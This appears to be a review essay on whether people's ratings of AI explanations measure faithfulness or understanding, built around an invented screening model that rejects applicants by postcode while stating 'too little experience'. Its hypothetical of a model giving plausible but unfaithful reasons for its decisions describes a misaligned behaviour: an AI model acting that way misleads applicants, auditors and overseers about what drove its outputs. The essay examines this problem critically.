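# Do people's ratings of AI explanations measure faithfulness and understanding?

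## Explanations, ratings and the properties they are meant to measure

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Its explanations range from a coloured overlay on an X-ray to a few sentences from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers often evaluate these explanations by asking people for ratings, which are stated judgements, usually given as a number on an agreement scale or a choice between two explanations. Many studies treat high ratings as evidence that an explanation describes the model accurately, or that its readers understand the model. These are separate conclusions, and a set of ratings might support one, both or neither.

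An invented example helps to distinguish them. An employer uses an LLM to screen applications for a job that requires three years of experience. The model rejects an applicant who has two years and gives "too little experience" as its reason. Someone at the company then changes only the postcode on the application and runs it again, and the model accepts it.

### Five properties that can come apart

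Most readers would find the stated reason perfectly sensible. That is plausibility: how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to a reader. The reason is also true of the applicant, who does fall a year short, so it has factual correctness, which concerns what an explanation states about the world or the task, whatever the model did. Faithfulness is where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, or, put more plainly, how accurately it describes what caused the output. The outcome turned on the postcode, and the explanation leaves the postcode out. (The swap alone does not prove that experience played no part. Perhaps the model rejects only people who are short of experience *and* live in certain areas. To find out, the employer would have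 to add a year of experience, restore the old postcode and run the application once more. Either way, a reader who takes the reason at face value gets the causes wrong.)

Other mismatches are possible. Suppose the applicant had six years of experience, but the model misread a date, counted two, and rejected the application for that reason. "Too little experience" would then be faithful but factually false. In the original case, "wrong postcode" would have been a far more faithful reason, but most recruiters would have found it absurd. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, separate plausibility from faithfulness with a thought experiment in which the explanation stays the same but the system behind it is replaced. If the employer installs a second model that rejects everyone with under three years of experience and ignores addresses, "too little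 experience" becomes faithful, but it is no more or less plausible than before because the wording is the same.

Faithfulness is a property of an explanation, while understanding is a state of the person who reads it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, where they call faithfulness "correctness". Understanding can be felt or demonstrated. Felt understanding is how well a person says or believes they understand the model, and demonstrated understanding is what they can do that requires understanding it, such as predicting its outputs. A recruiter who has read the explanation "too little experience" may report that she understands the decision completely, yet wrongly predict that the model will also reject the same application from the other postcode. A colleague who has seen several hundred decisions without explanations might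 predict this case correctly and still say he has no idea how the model works. A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee either kind of understanding, since a complete printout of the model's internal arithmetic would be entirely faithful but wouldn't help either recruiter understand the model.

Demonstrated understanding comes in degrees and involves several abilities. Baer and colleagues count an ability such as predicting a model's decisions as evidence of understanding, but say that no single ability captures all of it. Someone might predict the decisions well yet be unable to describe the rule behind them.

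Terminology varies across papers in the field. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, correctness, descriptive accuracy and several other names, and some writers call plausibility persuasiveness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a further property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps users reach a concrete goal. One such goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. The explanation given to the recruiter with the postcode problem does not help her do this.

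### Kinds of explanation

"Too little experience" is a self-explanation, an LLM's own account of why it gave an answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe self-explanations as natural-language text in which a model rationalises its own decisions. Systems differ in the order in which they generate the answer, ŷ, and the explanation, z, from the input, x. In a predict-then-explain system, as Sun sets it out, the model first draws an answer from p(ŷ | x), the probabilities of the possible answers given the input, and then draws an explanation from p(z | x, ŷ). That explanation cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer already existed. An explain-then-predict system reverses the order, drawing z from p(z | x) and then ŷ from p(ŷ | x, z). The answer then formally depends on the explanation, though the explanation may still omit the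 factor that decided it. Some systems generate the answer and explanation jointly.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, so it has the explain-then-predict form. Researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. People who use commercial models through the developers' programming interfaces usually cannot read it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, the readable "thinking" text is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI likewise withholds its models' raw reasoning and offers a summary on request. A participant who rates "the model's reasoning" from such a product is therefore rating a summary, and its faithfulness depends both on whether it matches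 the trace and on whether the trace matches what caused the answer.

A feature attribution is an explanation that marks which parts of the input affected the model's prediction. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is a list of n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, each estimating how important the corresponding token was to the prediction. Software often displays the list as a heatmap, with stronger colour on the parts that scored higher. The simplest way to estimate the numbers is to delete or mask one part of the input and measure how much the output changes. SHAP, a widely used method for data in tables, averages each feature's contribution to the prediction over all possible combinations of features. A faithful heatmap of the rejected application would have strong colour on the postcode.

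Few loan or job applicants can read a table of SHAP values, and this has led to another kind of explanation, in which an LLM writes a text about a *different* system. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, build such texts for decisions in credit, education and employment. A conventional classifier makes a prediction, SHAP scores its features, and the LLM receives the three highest-scoring features along with the applicant's profile and comparison figures for people whom the classifier accepted. In one of the resulting texts, a rejected borrower reads that the 48 months requested for repayment far exceed the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. Because the text is a translation of SHAP output, researchers can check it against that output line by line. The check covers the translation only. How well the SHAP values describe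 the classifier is a further question, and a text can reproduce them perfectly and inherit all their errors. (The same work deals with proxies, variables that correlate with a protected attribute such as race and so can stand in for it when the attribute itself is missing from the data. The postcode in the screening example could easily be one.)

The wording of such a text can vary a great deal while the underlying numbers stay the same. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, present one credit prediction in three versions. The first only lists SHAP values, such as +0.13 for a requested amount of 3,632 euros and −0.12 for the applicant's age of 22. The second, a description, puts each value into its own sentence. The third is a narrative, in which the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount" and the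 applicant's age then shifts the assessment the other way. The narrative reads much better, but it describes a sequence of events that the SHAP values do not support, since they are averages over all combinations of features and have no order. If participants preferred the narrative, their preference would reflect the writing and would not show which version was the most faithful.

### How a rating study gets to its conclusion

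A typical study recruits perhaps sixty participants, who may be online crowdworkers, specialists or college students. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that many papers recruit college students. The choice of participants affects the ratings. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing but a doctor may recognise as flawed.

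The researchers then prepare the stimuli, the material participants will see. This is usually a set of inputs, each with the model's output and an explanation, in two or more versions. For the screening model, version A might be "too little experience" and version B a vaguer "does not meet our requirements". A weak version B makes the comparison less informative, and *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers* describes studies whose alternative was plainly worse, with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

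Participants respond to items, which are statements or questions. A common item is a statement such as "This explanation is convincing", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Cedro and Martens list the qualities that earlier studies of explanatory texts asked about, including understandability, satisfaction, trustworthiness, convincingness and usability. Sun's list for natural-language explanations includes fluency, coherence, informativeness and helpfulness. Some researchers use a ready-made questionnaire, such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, while others ask a single question, such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" An item like "I understand how the system decides" measures how well participants feel they understand the system. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise describes the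 field's usual measures of understandability and ease of use as records of users' subjective perceptions.

Finally, the researchers average each person's answers across items, then average across people, and test whether the difference between versions is larger than chance would produce. If version A scores 4.2, version B scores 3.1, and the difference passes the test, they conclude that version A explains the model better.

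The 4.2 may be a sound summary of sixty people's answers, but "explains better" is a claim about how the text relates to the model, or about what readers now know. The procedure tested neither, since nobody changed the postcode or asked the participants to predict anything. The data support "explains better" only if it means that people find version A more convincing. Any stronger reading needs evidence that higher ratings go along with greater faithfulness or better understanding.

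### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and education researchers have long faced this problem, because intelligence, anxiety and reading ability are no easier to observe directly than understanding. Their measurement theory provides terms for describing it.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, distinguishes stability over time, equivalence between different versions of the measure, and internal consistency, meaning that the items all measure the same thing. When people do the rating, researchers also check how much the raters agree. If all sixty participants gave "too little experience" a 4 or a 5, and did so again a month later, their ratings would be very reliable, even if the explanation had misled all sixty in the same way.

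Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property, or construct, that researchers use it to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which includes a primer on the theory, treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. This matters for ratings of explanations because the same rating of 4.2 can be good evidence of plausibility and poor evidence of faithfulness. The primer also describes two threats to construct validity, both from the psychologist Samuel Messick. First, a measure can leave out part of the construct, as a questionnaire on understanding would if every item asked about clarity of wording. Second, scores can depend on something besides the construct. This would happen if smoother prose raised the ratings of the screening model's reasons and researchers read those ratings as a measure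 of faithfulness.

Researchers gather evidence for construct validity by comparing a measure with other measures and with outside standards. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. For example, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) compared a new test of AI knowledge with items from older, validated tests and required a correlation of at least 0.30, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Discriminant validity is the absence of correlation with things unrelated to the construct. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard that people have independent reason to care about. For the AI literacy test, the standards were professional or educational background (people trained in computer science should score higher) and results on a later follow-up test.

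For the screening model, a convergent check would compare the ratings with answers to a second questionnaire about how well people feel they understand the model. A criterion check would compare the ratings with how often the same people correctly predict the model's decisions when the postcode changes. The convergent check is much easier to run and to pass. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement counts as evidence only alongside a substantive account of why they measure the intended property. For example, a recruiter misled by a neatly worded explanation will probably give high ratings on both questionnaires.

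Similar concerns lie behind the best-known classification of ways to evaluate explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It has three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal property, such as how few features they mention. The human-grounded level includes both ratings and tests of ability. One human-grounded method is to ask people to choose the better of two explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call a "basic face-validity test". Face validity requires only that a measurement look plausible. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation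 and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they name a change to the input that would alter the output, as a recruiter who understood the screening model would do by naming the postcode.

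## Theoretical arguments: can a reader judge whether an explanation is faithful?

Participants in a rating study usually know nothing about the model beyond what the researchers show them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people in this position cannot judge faithfulness, and that researchers who want to measure it should leave human judgements of explanation quality out altogether. They make the argument in a few lines, within a list of guidelines, and some of it is implicit. Spelled out, it has six steps:

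1. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the reasoning process behind the output.
2. To judge the match, a person has to know what that process was.
3. Anyone who knew the process would have no need of an explanation.
4. So the people who need an explanation cannot judge whether it is faithful.
5. They can judge how convincing it is, and their ratings therefore measure plausibility.
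6. Researchers should not use these ratings to evaluate faithfulness.

Step 3 is true of ordinary users, but not of a researcher who builds a model to follow a rule she chose. She knows the process and needs no explanation, but she can still check one against the rule. The argument therefore applies only to raters who don't already know the model's process. People can still help test faithfulness without judging explanations. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg include among the existing tests, participants predict the model's outputs and researchers score the predictions.

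The same guidelines rule out judging explanations against "gold labels", which are explanations that people write in advance as the correct ones. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, whereas gold labels reflect what people think the model *should* do. For example, the screening model misread the dates of the applicant with six years of experience. A recruiter asked for the correct explanation would list reasons to accept him, so the faithful explanation, "too little experience", would score badly against her list.

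Step 5 is the weak point, because people may be able to use outward signs to judge something they cannot observe directly. Some shoppers, for example, are good at choosing ripe melons by smell, without seeing inside them. Ratings could similarly carry information about faithfulness if faithful explanations tended to look different from unfaithful ones.

### The same text from two models

A short derivation shows when a reader can judge whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a participant sees s, which consists of an input x, an output y and an explanation z. Her rating, r, depends on s and on facts about her, such as how strictly she uses the scale. The model's internal process, M, can affect her rating only through s, because she has no other information about M. The explanation's faithfulness, F, depends on both s and M.

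In Schuff and colleagues' thought experiment, one screening model replaces another. Suppose model A rejects every application from certain postcodes and ignores experience, while its replacement, model B, applies only the three-year rule. Both reject the original applicant, who has two years of experience and lives in one of those postcodes, and both give "too little experience" as the reason. Only B's explanation is faithful, but participants see the same page in both cases, so their average ratings of the two explanations will differ only by chance.

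The result extends to a whole set of explanations. Write r̄(s) for the average rating of the material s, and F̄(s) for the average faithfulness of all the explanations in the set that look exactly like s. Then

Cov(r, F) = Cov(r̄(s), F̄(s)).

The covariance on the left measures how much ratings and faithfulness vary together. It is the sum of two parts, one from variation among explanations that look identical and one from variation between explanations that look different. The first part is zero here because ratings of identical material cannot vary with the model behind it. Ratings can therefore correlate with faithfulness only through visible features that vary with it.

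An invented example shows how easily the correlation between ratings and faithfulness can change. Of 200 explanations for rejected job applications, 100 read "too little experience" and get an average rating of 4.2. The other 100 read "does not meet our requirements" and get 3.1. The vague text counts as faithful whenever the model really applied the job's requirements. If 70 of the specific explanations and 30 of the vague ones are faithful, the correlation between a text's average rating and its faithfulness is 0.40, and a researcher might call the ratings a weak but usable measure. In another set of models, 30 of the specific explanations and 70 of the vague ones could be faithful, perhaps because developers had trained the postcode-driven models to offer an acceptable-sounding reason. The correlation would then be −0.40, although participants read the same 200 texts and gave the same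 ratings.

In the first set, no reader could get above 0.40 from the texts alone, because 30 of the 100 specific explanations are unfaithful but look exactly like the other 70.

The way developers build explanation systems gives some reason to expect only a weak link between people's ratings and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component writes the explanation after training on examples that people wrote. This component learns to write sensible reasons, but nothing guarantees that they match what the main model did. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a similar point about LLMs, which developers optimise to give coherent and helpful answers and which tend to agree with their users. If nearly every explanation is fluent and sensible, a reader cannot use those qualities to pick out the faithful ones.

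### Better-informed readers

Under the derivation, a reader can do better only if she knows which kinds of text tend to be unfaithful or has information about the model beyond a single case.

An engineer who has spent months testing models that screen job applicants could rate their explanations more accurately than a recruiter. If she has found that the explanations often mention experience when the applicant's address decided the outcome, she can rate such explanations lower. But she learned this pattern by changing postcodes and watching the outputs, so the validity of her ratings depends on those tests and may not extend to a model that behaves differently. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee caution either. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues (2019) in which even experts were prone to trust the faithfulness of explanations too much.

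Subject-matter expertise can mislead a rater who is judging faithfulness. When a doctor recognises flawed medical reasoning in an explanation, the explanation may be faithfully reporting the model's own flawed reasoning. Likewise, a recruiter who can see from the file that the applicant has six years of experience will probably give the explanation "too little experience" a low rating, even though it is the actual reason for the rejection.

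Seeing many cases helps more directly. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many faithfulness tests, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models A and B reason differently, so under this assumption they must disagree on some applicants. For example, if two applicants both have two years of experience but only one lives in a postcode that A rejects, B rejects both and A rejects only that one. A reader who sees both of A's decisions can tell that "too little experience" is not the whole reason. Jacovi and Goldberg note that comparing similar cases is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, since a proof would require a very large number of cases or even every possible input.

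For this to work, participants need to see closely matched cases. They would be unlikely to notice the effect of a postcode from ten unrelated applications. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that an LLM can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, and that even deleting a comma can change its answer. The two applicants might therefore have received different decisions for reasons unrelated to their addresses. Running each application many times would settle the question, but then the reader is doing an experiment, and her opinion of the explanation adds nothing to the result.

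A reference explanation also gives the reader more information, but how much depends on its source. If the researchers know that model A rejects certain postcodes and tell participants, the participants can correctly rate "too little experience" as unfaithful. If a recruiter wrote the reference from the application alone, it would be the same for both models. The derivation then still applies, with the reference included in s, and the ratings measure how closely each explanation resembles what a recruiter would have written.

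### The feeling of understanding

The derivation does not cover ratings of understanding. When a recruiter rates how well she understands the screening model, she is describing her own state of mind, but Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, gives a reason to think she could be wrong. On his account, understanding is the ability to draw correct inferences, including inferences about what would have happened if things had been different, and the feeling of understanding is only a fallible sign of that ability.

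The philosopher J. D. Trout takes a more hostile view of the feeling of understanding. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), Trout argues that scientists and laypeople alike accept explanations because they "feel right", and that this feeling is a kind of confidence. Overconfidence contributes to it, as does hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. Trout says that to count as evidence for an explanation, the feeling should at least correlate with accurate descriptions of causes, and denies that it does. This requirement is essentially criterion validity, applied to a feeling instead of a questionnaire.

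Trout's support for the denial is partly historical. The ancient physician Galen presumably found it very satisfying to diagnose melancholy as an excess of black bile, and alchemists must have felt that their explanations fitted too. Trout concedes that the feeling has also accompanied correct theories, such as Darwin's account of the origin of species. A few famous cases on either side show that the feeling is fallible, but they cannot establish how strongly it correlates with the truth. The psychological support has a gap as well. Ylikoski objects that Trout cites no studies of how people assess explanations and relies on a general overconfidence bias that other researchers have challenged on methodological grounds. (Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding is an objective property of a person or depends on context. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* presents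 Trout and Henk de Regt as opposites on this question, but says that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.)

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) tested how well people judge their own understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again. Ylikoski says they did so after each stage, and reports that the ratings fell strongly from one stage to the next and that participants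 were often shocked at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Later work suggests that part of the drop has other causes. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 online participants. Each person rated their understanding of six items, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group retyped a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table gives average self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7, before and after the task.

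| Experiment | The item they explained | Items they did not explain | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | none |
| 2 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People who had tried to explain a zipper also became less sure about helicopters and, in the third experiment, about how snow forms. Ratings in the control group also fell, in the second experiment by roughly half as much as in the explanation groups. Earlier studies with control groups had usually found no such drop, so its size is uncertain, and Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that uneven dropout may have affected their comparison. Explaining something still lowered ratings more than retyping did, but the drops were small, around half a point or less. They also seem to reflect a general loss of confidence, since they extended to items the person had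 not tried to explain.

These experiments mainly measure how people's ratings of their own understanding change. The changes show that felt understanding is unstable, but they don't measure how far it departs from what people can do. The experiments were also about zippers and snow, and the participants had not just read an explanation of a model, though Chromik and colleagues (2021) later looked for the illusion in explainable AI.

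Some of the proposed causes would also apply to readers of AI explanations. Ylikoski reports Keil's suggestion that people who see what a part does can wrongly believe they also understand the levels beneath it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For these reasons, a recruiter who knows that the software screens for experience and can use it easily might rate her understanding highly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge, and may take a shallow explanation from such a source for a deep one. That is a conjecture about AI explanations, and the experiments on household devices do not test it.

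### Irrelevant detail in explanations

Other research varied the explanation and kept the topic the same. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four co-authors (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or bad explanation, with or without neuroscience. The neuroscience was irrelevant to the logic, and experts judged that it made the good explanations worse. Non-experts rated explanations higher when they included it, especially when the explanations were bad.

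The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so length alone might have produced the result. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two factors. For four of the original 18 phenomena, they wrote long and short versions of every explanation, with and without neuroscience. More than 300 students and online workers rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. The bad explanations were circular restatements of the phenomenon, which makes them very similar to placebic explanations.

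Explanations with neuroscience received an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, and the effects of neuroscience and length were independent. Quality had a much larger effect than either, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and bad ones −0.13. In a second study, 255 people chose the better of two explanations. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. In a third study, with 159 people, plain references to the brain had as much effect as technical terms.

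Other groups have replicated the effect of neuroscience text, but the evidence for a similar effect of brain images is weaker. An early study reported that brain images made accounts of research more persuasive. Several later studies did not find this, and Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, concluded that the claim had little empirical support.

These results fit the derivation well. Readers were fairly good at spotting circular explanations, because circularity is visible in the text, so satisfaction ratings can be informative about flaws of this kind. But a reader could not discover the postcode from the words "too little experience", however carefully they read them. Features that added nothing to an explanation also raised its rating by about a fifth of a point, and in the second study irrelevant neuroscience eliminated people's preference for the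 better explanation. Irrelevant material could likewise raise the rating of a long LLM explanation relative to a short one, so comparisons between them need to allow for this.

### Satisfaction and usefulness as goals

Some designers may not mind this, because they want satisfied users. If people enjoy reading why a service recommended a film, the explanation has achieved something, and a rating is a sensible way to measure it. Ylikoski, following Keil, says that the feeling of understanding also helps people recognize when they know enough to stop looking for more information, and that the pleasure of satisfying curiosity motivates learning.

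A false feeling of understanding is also harmful because the feeling leads people to stop looking. A recruiter who is satisfied with "too little experience" has no reason to check whether a different postcode would change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case here. Satisfaction can be a legitimate goal for both the film service and the court, but the court also needs to know what drove the prediction.

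In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that LLM self-explanations are highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very *actionable*, meaning that they can help people make informed decisions and take effective action. One of their reasons is that the usual faithfulness tests suit LLMs badly. Many of these tests delete words from the input and check whether the output changes, but an LLM may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the altered text looks odd. They therefore propose also evaluating what people can do with an explanation. In one proposed experiment, some participants would make decisions with self-explanations and others without, and researchers would compare the two groups' accuracy, calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), time and workload.

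Whether this proposal avoids the need to judge faithfulness depends on the action. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an LLM could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. They recommend treating self-explanations in this setting as arguments to weigh. The proposal does avoid the need here, because the doctor can check each item against the patient's records, and whether the evidence is true and relevant matters much more than whether it caused the model's own answer.

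An unfaithful explanation does not help the rejected applicant. Suppose she reads "too little experience", works for another year and applies again from the same address. If the postcode alone decided the first outcome, she will be rejected again. The explanation would also mislead an auditor looking for discrimination or a developer trying to repair the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues list auditing and debugging among the uses of self-explanations, and they accept that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They describe actionability as downstream of faithfulness and a complement to it. For these uses, somebody still has to establish that the explanation is faithful.

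Users' good results on a task cannot show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. The highlighting improves their decisions even though it is an entirely false description of the model's reasoning. Researchers who measured only the accuracy of those decisions would consider the explanations a success.

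Herrewijnen and colleagues do not test their proposal empirically, and one of the evaluations they suggest still relies partly on users' ratings. To find out whether self-explanations help non-experts interpret the output of other explanation methods, they would ask users to assess the explanations' quality and usefulness for their own tasks. They would also ask users to identify errors and decide when to override the system, and researchers can score those answers if they know where the errors are. The original objection applies to the quality assessments, because a recruiter who reads "too little experience" would have no reason to rate it poorly.

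## What rating questionnaires measure: evidence from scale development

Researchers who propose a way of explaining AI systems seldom test it on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* describes a search that found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 of them (1.4%) contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate an explanation method. Other reviews give higher figures. According to *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024), Adadi and colleagues found empirical evaluations in 5% of papers, and Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22%.

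When people do take part, researchers often rely on their opinions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises a review by Van der Waa and colleagues, who found that many studies relied heavily on subjective measures of satisfaction, trust and confidence. The pattern is similar in cancer imaging, where 193 of 371 publications checked their explanations in some way, according to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users, and only 10 used quantitative metrics. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 papers with user studies and found that most had basic weaknesses, such as having no baseline for comparison. These counts do not separate ratings from tests of what people can do, so they do not give the exact share of studies that used ratings alone.

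### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Many of these studies make up their own questions. Others use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed for people who have just worked with an AI system. Their paper, *Metrics for Explainable AI*, defines satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system, so the scale measures felt understanding by definition.

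The scale has eight items. In the version that *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reproduces, users rate how far they agree that the explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful to their goals, that it lets them know how the system works, and that it shows them how to use the system, how accurate it is and how trustworthy it is.

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help users form an accurate mental model of the system, which then helps them perform well and trust the system appropriately. They distinguish satisfaction from demonstrated understanding and recommend separate measures for each step. A researcher who reports high satisfaction as evidence of understanding has assumed the first step without testing it.

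Hoffman and colleagues tested content validity, which is whether the items cover the right aspects of what they are meant to measure, by giving nine draft items to 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers. Each person marked every item as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues counted both "essential" and "useful" as approval and calculated an index of agreement from −1 to +1. The index averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 in different professional groups, which they judged reasonably high against a recommended minimum of 0.50. They dropped one item, about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing.

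They then tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. (They call this discriminant validity, though not in the usual sense of the term.) The explanations were about how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers rated them. The good explanations scored much higher, but with so few people the difference fell short of conventional statistical significance. (The published figures also contain apparent misprints. The average total for the good explanations is 42.75, for example, although eight five-point items allow at most 40.)

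Hoffman and colleagues showed that researchers consider the scale's items relevant and that a few readers prefer a careful explanation to a visibly poor one. They conclude from this that the scale is valid, but they did not check whether the people who felt they understood cruise control could predict what it would do on a steep hill. They also did not test an explanation that was fluent and detailed but false, so their results cannot show how readers would rate one.

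The scale is still in use. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave it to 10 novices and 10 experts who had tried three explanation methods in a program for building models without writing code. They report that novices rated the explanations as "useful, accurate, and trustworthy". But in Hoffman and colleagues' wording, the accuracy item is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the *system* is. Readers could easily take "accurate" to mean that the explanations were faithful, which the participants had no way of knowing.

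### Three newer questionnaires

Later researchers have developed questionnaires with much larger samples. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for evaluating a whole session in which a user receives several explanations. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents one about the input features that explanations mention, such as a loan applicant's debt. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents one that measures how well users feel they can predict a system.

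All three teams used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Researchers usually interpret each group, called a factor, as one underlying property.

| Questionnaire | Items | People who rated | Factors | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 | 8 | none reported | good and bad explanations |
| XEQ | 18 | 238 | one dominant factor, four named dimensions | good and bad sessions |
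| Feature Understandability Scale | 8 or 9 | 1,440 | two | no outside measure |
| Perceived system predictability | 6 | 200, then another 200 | one, or three that are almost the same | a prediction test and other questionnaires |

Wijekoon and colleagues started with 40 items, most from older scales, including all eight from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. After they merged and revised these, 13 experts judged how relevant each item was, and 18 remained. Participants then rated a good or a deliberately poor session with one of two systems, a chatbot that recommends university courses or a program that assesses welfare applications. The poor sessions had less varied explanations that did not suit the user's questions or knowledge. The good sessions averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58. When 35 people repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76.

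Wijekoon and colleagues had assigned the items to four dimensions, called learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, but the answers suggested a single dominant factor. Of all 18 items, "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works" had the weakest connection to that factor, which accounts for only about a third of the variation in its answers. The overall XEQ score therefore reflects felt understanding less than it reflects, for example, whether the session met people's needs. The team did not compare the scores with performance. They also did not compare them with another questionnaire, because they knew of none that measured the quality of a whole session.

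The Feature Understandability Scale has a firmer factor structure. Rossberg and colleagues used half their participants to find the factors and the other half to confirm them, and two factors fitted the answers far better than one. The first covers whether people know what a feature means and how it was measured. The second covers whether they think the feature is important, whether a model should use it, and whether its influence on the outcome is fair.

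The second factor fits poorly in a scale of understanding. During development, a focus-group member suggested asking whether features, such as postcodes in mortgage predictions, were fair. Rossberg and colleagues replied that fairness had nothing to do with understanding a feature and left the idea out, but the final scale contains an item on fairness. A recruiter who knows what a postcode is but objects to its use in hiring would score lower than one who doesn't object. Rossberg and colleagues also define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it to someone else, but they never asked participants to explain anything.

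Of the four questionnaires, only perceived system predictability has been through a test of performance. In their first study, Schuff and colleagues showed people how an imaginary system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. They varied the number of examples and the system's consistency across five versions, and the differences between versions accounted for 25% of the variation in scores.

The second study used a real program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Participants saw 20 examples and then predicted the program's decisions on new sentences. Some had also seen how much each word counted, shown as a heatmap or bar chart. These explanations were faithful by design because they showed the word scores the program uses to decide.

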